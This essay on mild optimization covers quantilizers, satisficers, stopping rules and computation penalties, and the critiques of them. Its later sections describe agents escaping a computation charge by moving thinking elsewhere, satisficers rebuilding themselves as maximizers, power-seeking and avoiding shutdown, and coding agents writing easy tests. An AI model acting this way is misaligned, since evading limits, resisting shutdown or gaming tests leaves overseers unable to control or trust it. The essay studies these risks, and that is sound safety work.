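Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative to maximizing in 2015, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by likelihood, in which case a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best tenth of them. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system told to reduce cancer rates. A maximizer might do so by spreading some other fatal disease. A quantilizer would be unlikely to, because people hardly ever do that.

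The guarantee takes one step to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and c(a) the harm it does, which may be zero but not negative. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero (an action on the boundary may fall in between). No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

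expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or why their scores are too high.

No design with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If an agent chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, it would break the guarantee in the case where that action was the only harmful one. Every action therefore has a maximum probability, and a quantilizer gives the top-scoring actions that maximum. A maximizer puts all its probability on one action, so if people would take that action once in a million times, the maximizer's expected harm could be a million times theirs.

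The random choice matters as much as the modest standard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI system that must paint one car pink and may use any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. An extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance also qualifies. A quantilizer could choose that plan too, but only with a probability tied to how often it appears in the base distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee when the proxy score can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. In the opposite case, imitating the base distribution or maximizing has the better guarantee.

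Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately poor proxy scores, training them on the best-scoring fraction of human play. The maximizers all exploited the proxy scores. In a game where a one-legged robot had to hop forward, for example, the proxy score was how far the robot leaned forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true score in all three games. But only one of them, a 0.01-quantilizer in the hopping game, clearly beat an agent that imitated all the human play. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

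### The risk in each draw

A quantilizer can also be implemented as a simple stopping rule. Suppose an agent draws plans independently from a base distribution and takes the first one that scores above a fixed threshold. Plans above the threshold keep their relative probabilities from the base distribution, so the agent is a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a draw scores above the threshold. Carey likewise defines the quantilizer using a threshold on the score.

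If each draw clears the threshold with probability q, the agent needs 1/q draws on average, and its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful, the chance of choosing a harmful one is at most 5 in 10,000 when one draw in 5 clears the threshold, and at most 50 in 10,000 when one in 50 does. The actual risk is lower unless every harmful plan clears the threshold. At 10,000 expected draws, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

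An agent can choose a harmful plan only if it first draws one, and each draw has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n sampling, so its risk is at most n times that of the base distribution.

The best argument for limited search is probably that the benefit of each further draw shrinks while the possible harm from it doesn't. In the earlier example with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from 5 expected draws to 50 raises the average accepted value from 0.9 to 0.99 but multiplies the bound on harm by ten.

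The calculation suggests where to set the threshold as well. Let k be the average harm of a plan from the base distribution, on the same scale as the score. In the worst case, each draw adds k of expected harm on top of its search cost c. A designer who wants the best guaranteed result should therefore use the reservation value with k added to the cost:

E[max(0, X − z)] = c + k.

If k is 0.02 and computation is free, the agent in the even-spread example should still stop at the first plan that scores 0.8 or more. Because k does not fall with the price of computation, it keeps an optimal searcher from turning into a maximizer as computation gets cheaper.

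This argument depends on several assumptions. The draws must be independent, because an agent that keeps improving its last plan can arrive at one that the base distribution would almost never produce. Harmful plans must be rare in the base distribution. If 1 plan in 100 is harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, the bound for 50 expected draws is 50%. The search itself must be harmless, which may not be true if the agent tests plans by running code on a live system. The bound also covers only a single decision, so the risk adds up over thousands of decisions.

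Sampling from a language model fits these assumptions better than most kinds of search do, because the model's answers before any selection form a base distribution, and each sample is an independent draw from it. This fit does not show whether developers can trust those answers.

### Charging an agent for its own thinking

If an agent searches too hard because computation is too easy to use, its designers could add a penalty for computation. The essay *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes counting an agent's own thinking against its score. This is possible because the thinking takes place on physical chips, which are part of the world that the score can cover. If the penalty is high enough, an agent that maximizes its total score does best by settling for a plan that is merely good. Alex Graves's adaptive computation time already trains neural networks with this kind of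 penalty on the extra computation they use.

At least for an agent that samples from a trusted base distribution, the calculation with k suggests that the charge should equal the average harm of a plan from that distribution.

The essay's most interesting argument is that even a badly designed charge for computation might make agents somewhat less likely to evade it. Suppose an agent could avoid the charge by moving its computation to another machine. It would first have to find that plan, and as long as the charge for thinking is high, it tends to take the first plan that is good enough. If ordinary good plans are common, it will probably take one of those. A charge might also lead an agent to shut itself down once the charge for more work would exceed the gain, which would help with the coding agents that kept working after their tests had passed.

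The proposal remains speculative. The essay reports no experiments, and its author doesn't expect a simple version to keep an agent mild for long, because an agent with some chance of escaping the charge at each step will probably escape it eventually. It would also be hard to charge for choosing a plan without charging for carrying it out. A charge on both would favor plans that need little computation, whether or not they were safer.

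### Aiming for a target instead of the highest score

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes another design, in which agents aim for a target range on one or more measures instead of the highest possible score. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each. It succeeds if its expected totals fall within the range, and gains nothing by going beyond it.

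At each step, the agent uses a model of its environment to calculate which expected totals it could still reach after each possible action. It then picks any action. If that action would miss the target, the agent chooses randomly between it and another that misses on the other side, with probabilities set so that the average hits the target. Suppose the target is 5, the chosen action can lead only to totals between 6 and 9, and another action only to totals between 0 and 3. The agent can take the first action with probability 2/3 and aim for 6, and otherwise take the second and aim for 3, which averages 5. After acting, it updates the target for the next step.

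Many courses of action meet the target, so designers can use safety criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that resemble a trusted default policy, or that avoid situations where a malfunctioning agent could badly disrupt its surroundings. They advise against optimizing any of these criteria fully, because that would be maximizing again. Instead, the agent chooses at random, with safer actions more likely to be picked.

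Aspiration-based agents differ from satisficers in that their targets can have an upper limit. A satisficer has only a minimum, so the highest-scoring plan always qualifies, whereas an aspiration-based agent with a target of 5 has to avoid an expected total of 10. Even if the agent's first target has no effective upper limit, later targets may have one, because the method can narrow the range from step to step. A quantilizer gives some probability to every option in the top fraction of its base distribution, including the best one. An aspiration-based agent doesn't need a base distribution, but it lacks the quantilizer's bound on harm.

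Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet its target on average if the target is achievable and the model of the environment is correct, finite and free of loops. An average of 5 can come from a mixture of 0 and 10, so they also suggest favoring actions that keep the variance low. In their experiments, they measured how much computation the method needs in small random environments, but did not test whether the agents cause less harm than maximizers.

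## The case that limiting search does not make an agent safe

Limiting an agent's optimization protects people only if the limit stays in force and the plans the agent finds with little searching are mostly harmless. Critics doubt that either condition holds. Their objections are most damaging to satisficers, and some barely affect quantilizers.

### When computation gets cheaper

Like Stigler's car buyer, an agent that stops searching only because of search costs is still a maximizer, so it raises its threshold as the cost of computation falls. In the earlier example with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, dividing the cost of each draw by 10,000 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.998 and the average search from 5 draws to 500. The agent's goal hasn't changed, but if 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful, the upper bound on its risk of choosing one rises from 0.05% to 5%.

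The obvious reply is that designers can set the threshold independently of the search cost. An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.8 makes five draws on average, whatever a draw costs. It gives up the extra value it could gain by searching longer when draws cost less, which is the purpose of the limit.

A fixed threshold does have a weakness that a cost-based one lacks. An agent that stops because of cost has no reason to change its stopping rule, since the rule already gives it the highest net score. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that such an agent might keep the rule even if it could rewrite itself. An agent with an imposed threshold could often score higher without it, so something outside the agent may have to enforce the limit. The agents that kept using a failing search tool showed that merely stating a limit may not be enough.

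### The AI that never stops counting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a modest goal can lead to unlimited effort. Suppose an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips and gains nothing by making more. After making them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly or that its memories are real. Another check might reveal a mistake it could fix, so checking always looks slightly better than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists this as a case of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at people's expense.

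Wald's sequential test can be used to estimate how long the checking would last. Suppose a sensor reads "complete" on 70% of checks if the batch is complete and on 50% if it isn't. With a 5% error rate, confirming a complete batch takes about 32 checks on average. For an error rate of one in a million, the running total of evidence has to reach ln(999,999), or about 13.8, up from 2.94 at 5%. Each check adds 0.082 on average, so the test takes about 168 checks. Cutting the error rate by another factor of a thousand adds only about 84 more, so the AI gets very close to certainty quite quickly, though it never reaches it.

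If each check reduces the AI's payoff at all, the AI should therefore stop eventually. Suppose a correct batch is worth 1, each check subtracts c from the payoff, and p is the probability that this batch is wrong. Further checking can gain at most p in total, so the AI should stop by the time p falls below c. Even if c is only one billionth, this takes about 252 checks on average.

If checks don't lower an agent's score, the agent never has a reason to stop checking, because p never reaches zero. This can happen even when checks use up resources, if the score doesn't count those resources. For example, an AI scored only on paperclips doesn't lower its score by taking a city's electricity to run more checks.

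The calculation also fails if all the checks share an error. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensor is faulty and treats every batch as complete. If the batch was initially equally likely to be complete or incomplete, the probability of a mistake never falls much below 1 in 1,000, however many times the AI repeats the check. More readings from that sensor soon become worthless, but a different sensor might be valuable, so shared errors give the AI a reason to build new equipment. This is closer to what Bostrom feared than endless recounting. A new sensor also would not resolve his AI's doubts about its own memory.

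Designers can end the checking by accepting a 95% chance of success. Once the agent reaches that level, it gains nothing from another check, even a free one. A deadline also makes later checks worthless because they can't lead to repairs, although the agent might still overprepare beforehand. But drastic plans can also meet the 95% standard, as in the pink-car example.

### Building a maximizer as a good-enough plan

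One plan that could easily meet a satisficer's standard is to build a maximizer and let it do the job. Stuart Armstrong made this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), using an inequality:

E[U, if an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if an agent satisfices U].

When a maximizer and a satisficer use the same score, the maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, while the satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. The maximizer's expected score is therefore at least as high, unless others penalize it for being a maximizer. A satisficer with a complicated plan that would meet its standard could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer handle the plan. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this might be easier than following the plan as a satisficer.

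A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. She would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would refuse the offer, which would raise her expected total to 9.

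Other readers objected that the argument depends on how a satisficer is defined. If Sally chose whole strategies instead of single moves, she could plan to refuse the 9. One reader proposed an agent that scores 1 if it expects between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise. It would have no reason to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would make too many. Armstrong answered that this agent was just a maximizer with a bounded score. If that score depended on the actual number of paperclips, the agent would be open to Bostrom's objection, since it could always become a little more certain of the count.

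Armstrong's title seems too strong. The inequality suggests that if any of a satisficer's plans is good enough, becoming a maximizer is too, but a satisficer has no preference among good-enough plans. Whether it chooses to become a maximizer depends on how early its search finds that plan.

An agent that limits its search is still worrying if a dangerous plan is easy to find. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a lazy AI to a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind. In a page on Arbital, Yudkowsky adds that an agent could end up optimizing hard without building a complete new AI, because at many steps in its reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

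A penalty on thinking gives the agent a reason to move its computation to another machine, much like the escape described earlier. To prevent this, designers would have to penalize the agent for thinking done by its helpers and successors, but not for all the thinking that people do in the future. Even if the penalty limits the chance of escape to 1 in 1,000 at each step, the total chance reaches 63% after 1,000 steps and 99% after 5,000. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* warns that partial escapes could also speed up this process, since each one reduces the penalty on further thinking and so makes the next escape easier to find.

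The best reply to the delegation problem is to restrict which plans the agent can propose. A quantilizer does this through its base distribution. If people would build a maximizer in one case out of a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer would build one in at most one case out of ten million. But this requires such plans to be rare in the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Programmers often hand problems to optimizers. If they did so dangerously in 1 case out of 200, a 0.01-quantilizer could do so in up to 50% of cases.

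Designers could also have the harness block the agent from changing its own code or starting another AI system. But it's hard to decide what to block, because a program that finds the shortest delivery route is also a maximizer, and an agent that couldn't run one would be much less useful. Arbital proposes counting any optimization by the agent's creations against the agent's own limit, but doesn't explain how to measure that optimization.

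### Most goals favor staying switched on

A satisficer might be dangerous even if it never builds anything. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain environments, the best policy for most variations of a goal is to keep running and preserve options, because an agent that keeps running can bring about many more outcomes than one that has shut down. Turner and Tadepalli extended this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to many agents that don't maximize, including satisficers.

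In Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that chooses with equal probability among all the outcomes that reach its threshold. Simon's satisficer does the same if it comes across the options in random order. With a threshold of 3, the chances of survival are as follows.

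| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in two of the six cases, and equally likely to survive or die in the other four. On average it survives two thirds of the time, the same as the maximizer.

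The threshold doesn't affect this average, as long as at least one outcome is acceptable. If two outcomes swap values, they also swap their chances of being chosen, so each outcome is equally likely to be chosen when averaged over all the variations. With 999 ways to survive and one way to die, both agents would choose death one time in a thousand on average.

Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability, meaning that a change of goal can redirect the agent to a different kind of outcome. The result may not apply to a quantilizer whose base distribution favors ordinary human plans, because swapping the values of two plans doesn't change how often people would propose them. It also doesn't apply to an agent that isn't competent enough for a new goal to redirect it. An early game-playing system called DQN never got out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change in the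 rewards for collecting items could send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were harmless for much the same reason, but that reason weakens as agents become more competent.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that such theorems don't show that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad discusses the 2021 theorem but expects many of his points to apply to its successors. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. Power in the theorem also means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to help people.

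Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most variations of a goal favor going there. Either Dreamland solves the problem, or a sophisticated agent would recognize that the states in it are all much alike, in which case the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

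Thorstad's most convincing objection is that shuffling goals is a poor guide to the goals an agent is likely to have. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not close to having those values swapped. Training doesn't assign values at random either. Thorstad notes that GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how an agent would act, but he is right that the two-thirds figure in the Pac-Man example is not the probability that a trained agent will resist shutdown.

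*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited claim. The general argument often predicts nothing, because an agent's options can't be ranked by how much power they offer. It predicts more when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

Thorstad's reply weakens this argument against maximizers as much as the one against satisficers, so it does little to show that satisficing helps. A lower standard does not make an agent more willing to shut down, on average across variations of a goal.

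### What the limit costs

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) considered satisficers and quantilizers. They did not expect the safety benefits of either to justify the lost performance, because both restrict an agent's planning and actions across the board. They give no data for this judgment and acknowledge that most of the approaches they group with these designs remain untested in frontier systems. Their judgment still matters because developers are unlikely to use a design that they expect to greatly reduce performance. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that companies won't sell lazy AI, since customers don't want it and the industry is competitive.

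In the smaller experiments described earlier, Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule lost reward, while Carey's quantilizers beat the maximizers. The loss from limiting search probably depends on how much better the best plans are than the ordinary ones. When plans' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, stopping at the first plan worth at least 0.8 gives an average of 0.9. But suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is a breakthrough worth 100 and every other plan is worth 1. An agent that searches until it finds a breakthrough gets 100. A 0.1-quantilizer picks a breakthrough only 1% of the time, so it gets about 2 on average. Its guarantee makes all rare plans unlikely, including the very good ones. Its designers could choose a smaller q, but *Embedded Agency* warns that this may seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

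A theoretical result suggests that a limited agent can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy score causes a catastrophe unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into the score. But with any smaller amount, some proxy score lets a sufficiently constrained agent beat the present level of performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The law guarantees that a suitable score and limit exist, but not that designers can find them. Beating present performance may also not be enough for a company whose competitors use unconstrained agents.

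Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting what an agent optimizes for. A coding agent that writes both the tests and the program might learn to write tests that are easy to pass. Developers can instead reward each step only for an overseer's approval, not for later results, so that writing an easy test earns the agent nothing extra when the program passes it. They report that this prevented such cheating in experiments with language-model agents, and it was the only approach in the group that they considered tested. It can also reduce performance, because a simple version may leave agents unable to plan far ahead.

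### Does less searching mean smaller effects?

According to Shah and colleagues, limited optimization rests on the intuition that cheating takes more optimization to discover than the behavior that designers want. Much of the disagreement is about whether this is true and whether it also holds for harmful plans in general.

A limit on search affects how an agent chooses a plan, but a plan that is easy to find can still do great harm when the agent carries it out. Arbital warns that an agent might hit on an undemanding plan that still ends with whole galaxies turned into pink cars. A single command can delete a company's records, and a single sentence can tell another AI to maximize something. Limiting search could plausibly prevent some other failures, because an agent would probably come across many ordinary plans before it found an obscure flaw in its scoring, or an unusual chemical that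 kills people as well as cancer cells.

If plans like these are easy to find, designers also have to limit effects directly. For example, an agent without permission to delete the records can't delete them, however long it searches. Arbital recommends combining mild optimization with a small, achievable goal and a penalty for side effects. Shah and colleagues discuss giving agents only well-defined tasks and a clearly limited set of resources.

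Harmful plans may also become easier to find as models improve. A better model might propose in its first draft a plan that an older one would have needed 10,000 drafts to find. If that plan is harmful and scores above the threshold, a satisficer will accept it without searching further.
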